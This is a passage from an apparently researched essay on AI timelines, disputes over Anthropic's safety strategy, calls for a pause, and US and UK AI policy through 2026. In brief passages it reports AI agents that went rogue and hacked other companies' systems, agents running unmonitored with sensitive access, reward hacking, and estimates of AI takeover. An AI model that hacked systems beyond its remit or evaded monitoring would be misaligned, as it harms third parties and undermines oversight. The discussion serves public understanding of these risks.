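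Meanwhile, the forecast of slower change was gaining respect. Narayanan and Kapoor noticed a surge of interest in their essay after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, which disappointed many users. Three opinion articles in the *New York Times* discussed the essay in a single month. *Prospect* contrasted the two Princeton researchers with "AI prophets like Kokotajlo". A reviewer for the law journal *Jotwell* thought "AI as Normal Technology" might become a catchphrase for legal scholars and policy specialists, as "surveillance capitalism" had.

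Narayanan and Kapoor found the surge strange. Their argument had never depended on AI progress stalling, and they wondered how good people's evidence could be if one product launch changed their view of the future. The episode is a fairly clear example of perceived timelines affecting an essay's standing. GPT-5 made AGI seem further away, and "AI as Normal Technology" benefited because readers associated it with slow progress, even though the launch provided no new evidence about whether AI was controllable or how quickly institutions adapt.

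By the autumn of 2026 the trend had reversed. The November update by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues put a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, the year in the scenario's title, if nobody deliberately slowed development. That milestone is narrower than strong AGI, so we cannot measure the shift by subtracting one date from the other, but the forecast had clearly moved earlier.

People outside the project were also changing their minds. On 13 November the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews many leading AI researchers, published *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it had advanced so quickly in mathematics. Narayanan and Kapoor could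 accept the progress in mathematics as new evidence about capabilities and still expect hospitals and courts to change slowly.

### Who forecast well

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared about eighteen months of forecasts with what happened. He included his own, some of which he made for a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute.

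| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
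| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's but still much too low. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. AI company leaders were usually slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they predicted would happen in six months tended to take six to eighteen. He rated *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, since events had moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario.

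The Forecasting Research Institute had reached a similar result in 2025, when it scored the short-range questions from its 2022 tournament. Both superforecasters and AI experts had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

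These results count against some of Narayanan and Kapoor's advice. In a 2024 essay, they wrote that anyone who trusted estimates of extinction risk at all should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts', because training in forecasting usually beats specialist knowledge. But the experts did better at forecasting AI capabilities. In late 2024, Kapoor and Narayanan also urged journalists and policymakers to stop deferring to company insiders, arguing that insiders had commercial reasons to exaggerate and no special ability to predict. Insiders did have that incentive, but Todd's evidence suggests their forecasts were more accurate than most.

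Still, eighteen months is a short test, and AI advanced unusually fast during it. Anyone inclined to predict rapid progress would have scored well, whether or not they had any special insight. Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss, and most of them concern capabilities and revenue. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he and most other forecasters expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and there has been none.

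### Whether accuracy about capabilities earns authority about risk

*AI 2027* cites its team's forecasting record. The foreword mentions that Lifland is a leading competitive forecaster and that Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* had "aged remarkably well". Narayanan and Kapoor agree that the essay's predictions about technology were eerily accurate, but add that its predictions about social effects were mostly wrong even in direction, as Kokotajlo conceded in a discussion with one of them.

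Extinction risk depends on when advanced AI arrives and on what happens once it does. In the simple model of priority, a good record on capabilities supports a forecaster's estimate of *pₜ*, the chance that advanced AI arrives in a given year. It provides much less support for an estimate of the harm that a research project would avert, which depends on whether the AI would pursue the wrong goals, whether anyone would notice and whether people could still stop it. Consistent with this, when the Forecasting Research Institute scored forecasts, it found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on short-range questions and their estimates of existential risk, so choosing the best forecasters would not have settled which estimate to believe.

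A good record on timelines should still carry some weight with sceptics. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that skill at predicting AI milestones is evidence of skill at predicting later ones. By that standard, they should take the AI Futures Project's dates for automated research more seriously than they did in 2025, even if they continue to ignore its estimates of catastrophe. They have also said that AI improving itself would count most against their view, and Lifland and his colleagues now expect to see within about a year whether that happens.

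## Researchers who share short timelines and still reject each other's work

Many people who expect AI to take over its own development within a few years do not accept one another's work as a contribution to safety. Since they share this forecast, differing timelines do not explain their division. They disagree most bitterly about whether to do safety research inside the companies building the technology. The dispute centres on Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI staff in 2021 that makes the Claude models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was one of the advisers behind Karnofsky's 2016 forecast and co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

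### Anthropic's "calculated bet"

Anthropic bases the case for its existence on a forecast. In a passage quoted by the Hacker News commenter kouteiheika, the company accepts that it may be building one of the most dangerous technologies in history and calls its decision to continue "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic would rather have developers who care about safety at the frontier than leave it to others. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), Amodei wrote that such a developer makes useful products, speaks honestly about risks and benefits, and works with anyone serious about getting AI right.

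The bet has practical attractions. Researchers can study the most capable models only if somebody gives them access, and they can more easily change how a company trains its models if they work there. A company with a leading product also has more influence when governments write rules.

Critics answer that even a careful AI company adds to the competition by raising money, hiring talented people and releasing products that its rivals try to beat, which leaves everyone less time to prepare. Its reputation may do further damage, because people who would never join an ordinary AI company may join one that promises to be careful, and officials may supervise it less closely. Safety research had little legitimacy in 2009, but these critics argue that it now has enough to make a dangerous project look respectable.

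An example with invented numbers shows how people with the same timeline can reach opposite verdicts on an AI company. Suppose a supporter thinks a careful company has a one-in-four chance of building superintelligence first, and that its care would then cut the chance of catastrophe by 20 percentage points. Its presence in the race lowers the risk by 5 points (0.25 × 20). Suppose also that the company brings superintelligence forward by six months and that each lost year of preparation adds 4 points of risk, so its presence also raises the risk by 2 points. On balance, the company lowers the risk by 3 points. A critic who expects the company to abandon most of its precautions under pressure might think its care would cut the risk by only 4 points instead of 20. Its presence then lowers the risk by 1 point and still raises it by 2, a net increase of 1 point. The supporter and the critic agree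 about the date and about how bad a catastrophe would be, but disagree about whether the company will keep its promises.

### Testing the bet

The claim that powerful AI is coming regardless of what any one company does has a good deal of support. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades developers in the United States, China and Europe, so the race would not end if one company left. But the claim also assumes that nobody else would slow down if one company did, and people with short timelines disagree about that.

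Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, argued in the autumn of 2026 against asking a single company to pause alone. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on safety at OpenAI and DeepMind, replied on 3 November in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that Alexander had attacked a weak version of the idea. Irving proposed that a leading company stop its largest training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments, and move the staff to alignment and product work. It would resume training if its rivals did not follow, which would limit its losses. Alexander thought companies would be more willing to promise to pause on condition that others did, but Irving doubted this because such a promise would oblige a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals. Irving's case rests on reasoning about incentives, and only a trial would show whether rivals would follow, though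 developers that continue because they expect others to continue help make that expectation true.

Whether Anthropic is more careful than the company that would otherwise take its place depends on the company. The Future of Life Institute gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, so some developers are much less careful. But it ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment and listed Anthropic among the companies that had once banned military uses of their models and later sought defence partnerships. Having Anthropic at the front may be a large improvement over having xAI there, but only a small one over OpenAI.

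Critics have the most evidence about whether Anthropic stays careful when caution puts it at a disadvantage. In February 2026 the company rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that the company had withdrawn its commitment not to release potentially unsafe models and now intended to keep pace with its competitors even when that was unsafe. Anthropic promised to be stricter only if it was in the lead. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the world might end up less safe.

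This applies the calculated bet to the company's own promises. The argument is coherent, but a company could use it to excuse almost any concession as long as some rival is less careful. It also removes the commitment when the race is close, which is when outsiders most want the company to be bound by it.

The rest of the record is mixed. According to The Next Web, Anthropic at first kept its strongest model from the public because of safety concerns, but it brought out a version only four days before it applied to list its shares. Holding back a product usually costs a company money, so the first decision is some evidence of sincerity. The later release might reflect better safeguards or commercial pressure, and we can't tell which from the timing alone. In August Anthropic published a report on the risks of its own models that was fairly candid about the company's own mistakes. Mowshowitz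 (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, discusses several of these lapses, including AI agents that ran unmonitored with access to sensitive resources, and training on examples of misaligned behaviour.

Some critics distrust Anthropic's structure more than its conduct. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises a post alleging that investors have too much influence over Anthropic's board, that the company never specified how it would decide to stop scaling up its models, and that it hid non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements. If the allegations are right, the sincerity of the company's leaders offers limited protection.

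The charge that Anthropic has sped up the race is plausible, but the effect is very hard to measure. The company raised more than $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, and some of that will pay for more capable models. Without Anthropic, investors might have put much of the same money into its rivals. Any estimate of the time lost, whether six months or two years, therefore depends on assumptions about what would have happened if the company had not existed.

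### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 9 September 2026, Fortune reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had publicly resigned. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his warning that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Coxon evidently took the prospect of very powerful AI as seriously as Anthropic does, but concluded that he should leave.

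In City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. The company pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities in biology and cybersecurity, and to its scaling policy, which it had loosened seven months earlier. This answers critics who think Anthropic is more careless than its competitors, but not Coxon, whose complaint was about the race itself.

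Some people suspected that the resignation was a stunt, since talk of doom has often helped Anthropic's reputation. The State of AI, a small news site, thought this unlikely because no bank preparing a share sale wants such a headline in the weeks before it. *The AI Tipping Point*, a TIME feature (Perrigo, 2026), said the resignation had drawn attention to AI safety.

One resignation is weak evidence about who is right. Many of Coxon's colleagues had similar information and stayed, though they also had salaries, friends and shares to consider. But the resignation does show that people can disagree even when they have the same forecast and have worked at the same company.

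### The November statement

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". They also say it uses its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while weakening its pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. They conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" and call on people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

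The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the one-sentence warning about extinction in 2023, led the effort, although in its own announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), it described itself as joining a coalition. It gave three more specific charges, which Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, summarises:

- Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as one of the company's main advantages.
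- It dropped its commitments to pause on its own when it revised the scaling policy in February.
- It lobbied to weaken bills on AI safety.

The change to the scaling policy is the easiest of these to check, and Anthropic has defended it openly. The charge about investors describes an awkward position, but both things the company tells people could be true, because self-improving AI might be extremely profitable for whoever builds it and extremely dangerous for everyone.

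*Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) reported about 430 signatures by the evening of 19 November. *AISN #86*, the Center's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), reported that there were more than 1,000 five days later. Anyone could add a name through the website, so the range of prominent signatories is more informative than the total.

The signatories include Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, and Émile Torres, who together with Timnit Gebru has argued that the safety movement has roots in eugenics. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, signed, as did Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who has long been sceptical of predictions that AI will destroy humanity, also signed. Other signatories include Thomas Dietterich, the former AAAI president who in 2015 thought a loss of control worth investigating even if the danger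 was small and distant, and Irving, who founded Resolution, the organisation that received Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant.

Constantin quotes Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center, as saying that the coalition's members "disagree on almost everything", so they are unlikely to share a timeline. Like the open letter of 2015, the statement they signed contains no date, and people could sign it for incompatible reasons. A defender of open models may take "self-serving regulation" to mean rules that would shut out small developers, while a safety advocate may take it to mean rules that are too weak, which is closer to the Center's own charge about lobbying. The signatures are good evidence that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but we can learn little from them about what its critics want it to do.

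Other critics reject Anthropic's claims to safety for nearly opposite reasons. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that the company has focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm its current chatbots can do, and that it is now dropping a "veneer of safety". The hacker forum commenter kouteiheika objects to the company's defence work and fears that a rich and powerful few will monopolise the technology. Neither complaint depends on a view about when superintelligence will arrive.

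### Paul Christiano's call for a pause

Paul Christiano, who argued in 2016 for studying alignment on existing kinds of AI, now has one of the shortest timelines of any leading safety researcher. In a November 2026 interview, published as Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development did not slow. He thought the risk of AI taking over during that year was nearer 10% than 1%, and significantly higher than 10% if developers went at full speed. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano gave a 50% chance of disaster overall if people press ahead as fast as they can.

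Christiano wants companies to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their research secrets and their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who steals them run it. If a company developed superintelligence and then held it back for safety reasons, China or someone else might steal it and continue developing it. The company could then no longer slow progress, even if it saw its models going wrong. So he thinks developers should pause before the period of rapid progress, while pausing can still work.

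He expects that better grading of models' work and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single existing approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence. The remaining hope is that AI systems will solve the problem during the period of rapid improvement, which was Leike's hope for Superalignment in 2023.

Christiano has nevertheless joined OpenAI's board, though he gave the interview as a private citizen. He evidently does not think that wanting a pause obliges him to stay away from AI companies. Coxon, who left one, reached a different conclusion about his own position, which is hard to explain by a difference in their forecasts.

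Irving also wants a pause, and his timeline is looser. In his TIME essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he put the chance that superhuman AI kills everyone at about 50% and said that what people do over the next two to ten years will decide the outcome. He gave the figure, without claiming it was precise, to emphasise that researchers have not settled several basic questions, and he does not expect them to do so before it is too late to change course.

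People who want a pause still disagree about research. In August 2026 Irving debated Yudkowsky at a conference on alignment theory. They took turns stating beliefs and held a hand high or low to show how much they disagreed. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records Yudkowsky's opening belief that aligning superintelligence is beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement. On Yudkowsky's view, an organisation like Resolution is attempting something that present institutions can't do, however little time is left.

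### Kokotajlo and Erdil

The opposite case would be people who agree about what to do despite having different timelines. On 27 November Patel published a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo, who led *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. In April 2025, while launching a company to automate all work, Erdil had told Patel that AGI was about three decades away. Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025) describes him and his co-founder at that time as rejecting "alignment" altogether as a way to frame the problem. By 2026 his median date for full automation was 2040.

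Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about a software-only singularity, the loop from *AI 2027* in which AI speeds up AI research while the stock of computer chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed. The loop might deliver ten years of progress in about six months. Erdil did not think the evidence justified much confidence that it would produce that much progress before petering out. Kokotajlo expected, by a slim margin, that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027. He expected progress to accelerate after that, probably by a lot.

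In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) found that the researchers agreed on much more than he had expected.

| Question | Kokotajlo | Erdil |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 | Above 50% | About 20% |
| Prediction for 2027 | Superintelligence | AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store, and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed |
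| Whether to slow down | Without a substantial slowdown, people will probably lose control within a couple of years | Too early to pause |
| Whether society needs a serious plan | Yes | Yes |
| Relations with China | Stop antagonising it if a treaty will be needed | The same |

They thought their probabilities did not differ much. In either case, the situation was extreme enough to require a sensible plan. Kokotajlo's team had already proposed one in *AI 2040*, which describes how the United States and China might delay superintelligence together. He discussed it on a Lawfare podcast.

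But Kokotajlo and Erdil still disagree on the most urgent practical question. Kokotajlo wants the companies to slow down substantially, while Erdil thinks it is too soon to pause. In the simple model of priority, moving from 20% to 50% makes the case for acting 2.5 times as strong, which can change a decision only if it was already fairly close. The two men also disagreed about how AI systems would treat people if the systems were far more numerous and capable, and about how reassuring it is that current systems mostly seem nice. Estimates on that question could easily differ by more than a factor of 2.5, so it may explain as much of their disagreement about a pause as their timelines do.

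On a podcast, a forecaster who expects superintelligence next year and one whose median forecast for full automation is fourteen years away agreed more easily on diplomacy than Anthropic and Coxon did on whether to build the technology. Two people are a small sample, and the host chose them because they were willing to talk.

### Strategy, trust and values

Most of these disagreements are about facts, though some of the facts are hard to establish. The people involved could all want the same future for humanity and still disagree. Alexander and Irving disagree about how companies respond to one another, and Yudkowsky and Irving about how difficult a technical problem is. Anthropic's supporters and critics disagree about whether a company under commercial pressure will do what it has promised.

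Disputes about whether to trust a company differ from the others because the company controls much of the evidence. Outsiders can read its safety policy but cannot easily see how managers apply it when a rival is about to release a better model. A new forecast would do little to reassure them, and if anything a shorter one makes misplaced trust more harmful. Auditors with access to the company's records, or a promise the company could not withdraw, might reassure them.

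Values matter more in some cases. Katja Grace's *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) lists points on which she differs from others who worry about AI. She thinks failing to stop dangerous AI would be vastly worse than stopping too much of it, but says people around her worry a great deal about over-regulation. Some of them may care more about the medicines and wealth that a delay would postpone. But Grace also thinks a society that stopped AI development would be unlikely to go an extremely long time without restarting it, so the fear of over-regulation also depends partly on a prediction about politics.

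Khlaaf's objection is about whose harm should come first, and agreeing on strategy would not resolve it. Kokotajlo and Erdil also discussed whether superintelligent machines would be more like humanity's descendants or like invaders. The answer depends partly on how the machines would behave and partly on whether a person would be content to see them inherit the world.

Judging by the public record, people with short timelines disagree mainly about strategy and trust. That record probably understates the role of values, because people who want to persuade an opponent choose arguments the opponent might accept. It also leaves out personal interests. An Anthropic employee with valuable shares and a campaigner who has spent years opposing the company both have reasons to find their own side's strategy convincing.

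Differing forecasts still cause some disagreements that appear to be about whether progress is good. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz discusses an open letter that asked for limits on the speed of AI progress. Its opponents said they wanted AI to go fast, but in his account they meant a speed that was modest compared with what the signatories feared. Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compared the proposal to refusing to fit a rocket engine that would take a car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour. Mowshowitz argues that most signatories would be content with progress at least as fast as their opponents want. He sympathises with the signatories and may be too generous to them, but if he is right, much of the quarrel is about takeoff speed. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and asked for plans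 that would work whether or not one arrived that year.

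## How governments took up and dropped the idea of imminent AGI

In October 2016 White House officials wanted plans that would work whether or not very capable AI was close, as Mowshowitz did ten years later. The officials saw this as a reason to pay little attention to superintelligence. Over the next decade the American government opened a safety institute, mocked people who expected AGI soon, and then signed an agreement with AI companies on controls and audits. Forecasts explain some of these changes much better than others.

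### The White House report of October 2016

The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) set out the Obama administration's view of AI. In a covering letter, two of the president's senior advisers wrote that machines were "very unlikely" to match people's general intelligence within twenty years. The council's technology committee agreed with what it saw as the consensus among private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. It concluded that worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy".

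The committee had in mind past failures such as the AI pioneer Herbert Simon's 1957 prediction that computers would outplay people at chess within a decade, which took forty years. But officials also cited a survey, apparently Müller and Bostrom's, in which half the respondents saw at least an even chance of human-level AI by 2040. If "very unlikely" before late 2036 means a 10% chance, anyone who accepted both forecasts would have to assign another 40 percentage points to the following four years. The officials evidently trusted the private-sector experts more than the survey.

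They also argued that the right policies for the near and medium term were "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears were justified. They said the government should deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety, and pay for research on longer-term capabilities. This argument also depends on timelines. If superintelligence is decades away, better computer security and more research are sensible first steps for everybody. If it may be two years away, a government might want to approve each new model before release, which people who doubt the danger would oppose.

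The White House received 161 responses to its request for comments. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) collects some that concern safety. AAAI told the government that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, but it also wanted money for a new discipline of "AI Safety Engineering". The Niskanen Center, a think tank, wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". The laboratory X, formerly Google X, endorsed the research problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which officials also discussed in their report. Officials who rejected the urgent forecast had still taken notice of the research agenda, and MIRI called the result "very promising".

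President Obama told *Wired* that general AI was "a reasonably long way away". He thought that if it took three or five decades, later generations would "be able to see it coming and figure it out". His view, like Ng's comparison with Mars, depended on a long warning. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, a researcher who had published a book on superintelligent machines in 2002 objected that officials had underestimated the technology and therefore made weak recommendations on transparency.

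Officials' timelines for general AI seem to have been a real reason they gave it low priority in 2016. They explained in writing how far off they thought it was, superintelligence was not an issue in that autumn's election, and no accident had forced them to respond.

### Bletchley and the first safety institutes

Seven years later, British ministers cited surprise as their reason for acting. In the foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), they called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, wrote to a House of Lords committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023) that the institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Her letter was dated 2 November, during the first global summit on AI safety, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park.

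The UK government could justify the institute without predicting when AGI would arrive. For the summit, it defined "frontier AI" as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, so the models covered change as the technology advances. The institute would test such models before and after release and study risks ranging from bias and misinformation to a complete loss of human control, which the government described as extreme but most unlikely. Officials could include loss of control because it would be so serious, without accepting that it was near.

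People from the safety community also gained government jobs. Ian Hogarth, chair of the AI Safety Institute, was an investor who had warned in the *Financial Times* in April 2023 about a race to "God-like AI". He recalled in an institute progress report that the department had one AI researcher when he arrived that June. The institute had 23 technical researchers after about eight months and more than 30 after nearly a year. Jade Leung, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, became chief technology officer. Geoffrey Irving, who later founded Resolution, joined from Google DeepMind as a research director. The Oxford neuroscientist Chris Summerfield led research on AI's effects on society.

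The American institute opened inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and in April 2024 Paul Christiano became its head of AI safety. VentureBeat had reported in March that some NIST staff were threatening to resign over the expected appointment because they feared his links to effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity. That objection concerned his values rather than his AI timeline. The institute's strategic vision that May rested on two principles, that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science, neither of which requires a forecast.

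ChatGPT shortened many people's forecasts, and ministers could also try it for themselves, so we cannot tell from the founding of the institutes whether the shorter forecasts or the visibility of ChatGPT mattered more. Ministers themselves stressed the surprise. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, also wanted Britain to lead on the subject, and the public warnings that spring had given him an opportunity to do so.

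### Two new names in 2025

Britain's AI Safety Institute survived the change of government from Sunak's Conservatives to Labour in July 2024, and in February 2025 Labour renamed it the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The change dropped a subject that mattered to the AI ethics community but left most of the technical work in place. The institute still tests leading models before release and offers more than £15 million in research grants.

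The American election had a much larger effect. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. In February his vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed America's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. The centre was to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. This set a standard of evidence, but the administration could decide for itself which risks met it.

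Longer timelines cannot explain this turn, because forecasts were still short. In January 2025, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was "now confident" it knew how to build AGI (Goldman, 2025, *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*). *AI 2027*, with its short timeline, appeared in April. If forecasts had determined official attention, the American government should have been expanding its institute that spring.

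### Sacks and Krishnan after GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Two days later David Sacks, the White House special adviser for AI and crypto, posted a long statement on X, which Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported and Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted. It opened with "The Doomer narratives were wrong." ("Doomer" is a mocking name for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe.)

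Sacks wrote that these narratives were predicated on a "rapid take-off" to AGI, in which the leading model would improve itself and leave the others behind. He saw the opposite happening, with the leading models scoring about equally well, companies repeatedly overtaking one another, and models specialising. He thought predictions of mass unemployment were "as overhyped as AGI itself", but admitted that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change".

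This argument was mainly about takeoff speed, and it was weak evidence even on that. The prediction he attacked concerns what happens once AI can do most AI research without people, which no model could do in August 2025. Close competition before that point is compatible with a fast takeoff afterwards. It is also compatible with a short timeline, since rivals who keep overtaking one another have a strong incentive to hurry. His observations count against the narrower claim that one company would already have pulled far ahead.

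Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, said "this notion of imminent AGI" had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, 2025, *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*). Critics in AI ethics had also called talk of future AI a distraction, but they wanted more regulation of companies, while Krishnan's administration wanted less. Krishnan also treated the failed forecast as proof that the forecasters had done damage. That would not follow even if the date had been wrong, because work on controlling AI could still be useful if AGI arrived later.

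Mowshowitz replied that GPT-5 was a modest improvement on OpenAI's other recent models and a very large one on the original GPT-4, so progress was on trend. He granted that the launch was some evidence against AGI within six months or perhaps a year, but objected to officials using it to justify planning as though AGI were decades away. He also quoted the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks the difference between a six-year and a fifteen-year median matters little for policy, and that a rise from 20% to 50% in the chance that AI fully automates its own research within three years should matter much more. No single product launch could have ruled out such automation within three years.

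The order of events suggests that the claim about dates served to defend a policy the administration already had. Trump had revoked the order, Vance had given his speech and Lutnick had renamed the institute before GPT-5 was released. Sacks thought the most likely bad outcome was an alliance of corporate and state power that used "Trust & Safety" for censorship. Lutnick's complaint was similar.

Sacks soon attacked the safety community without mentioning dates. That November, according to Fortune (2025), he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a billion-dollar effort by effective altruist donors, including Dustin Moskovitz. In January 2026 he warned that pessimism could make America lose the AI race, Fortune (2026) reported. The charge about money is partly true, because Moskovitz's fortune does pay for a large share of safety research. But it is an argument about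 who may speak for the public, and it doesn't depend on when AGI arrives.

### The same president changes course

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The one-page agreement provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The companies promised to work with auditors to check whether AI systems behave as their designers intended, and to try to stop their tools from breaking into other systems. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". Sacks, who had left his White House post by June, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

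This is the most useful comparison of the decade because the president and most of the companies were the same as in August 2025, although several other things had changed.

The most obvious was a run of incidents. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters report, says that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents had gone rogue and hacked into other companies' systems. On 15 September, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) described the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressing for a vote on their AI bill. Two weeks later, the companies promised in writing to prevent this kind of intrusion.

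An election was also five weeks away. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from 17 to 20 September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good. Communities were fighting new data centres over electricity and water, so some of the pressure on Republicans was unrelated to rogue agents. But the election alone cannot explain the accord's content, since a president worried only about electricity bills would not have needed model audits.

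Industry pressure better explains why the accord was voluntary. In 2025 several of the biggest personal donations to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump political committee, came from people who ran or invested in AI companies. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife gave $25 million. But the donations came before the change of course, so they cannot explain why it happened that September.

Forecast timelines had also shortened, which may have made officials more willing to believe the incidents mattered. But the accord concerns what AI systems were already doing, and it came before Lifland and colleagues' November forecast and Patel's change of mind. On this evidence, the incidents influenced officials more than the forecasts did. The incidents provided the demonstrations in working systems that the administration had asked for in 2025, but they also frightened voters, so we cannot fully separate the effect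 of the evidence from the effect of political pressure.

The accord's name is a poor guide to what officials expect. On the same day, Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever they had written it. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate. Because the term now covers even ordinary AI such as spam filters, officials could adopt a word that Bostrom's critics had mocked without accepting his argument.

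### Audits without an independent institute

The companies' obligations became more definite on 3 December. Each must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor by the end of the month (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. The deadlines leave very little time to audit something as complicated as a frontier model, so the companies may meet them by signing contracts well before anybody has examined much.

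Meanwhile the government's testing centre had become weaker. It had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) reported that by November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The president was paying attention to safety again, but the scientists the government employed to study it had lost some of their independence and their means of persuading their peers.

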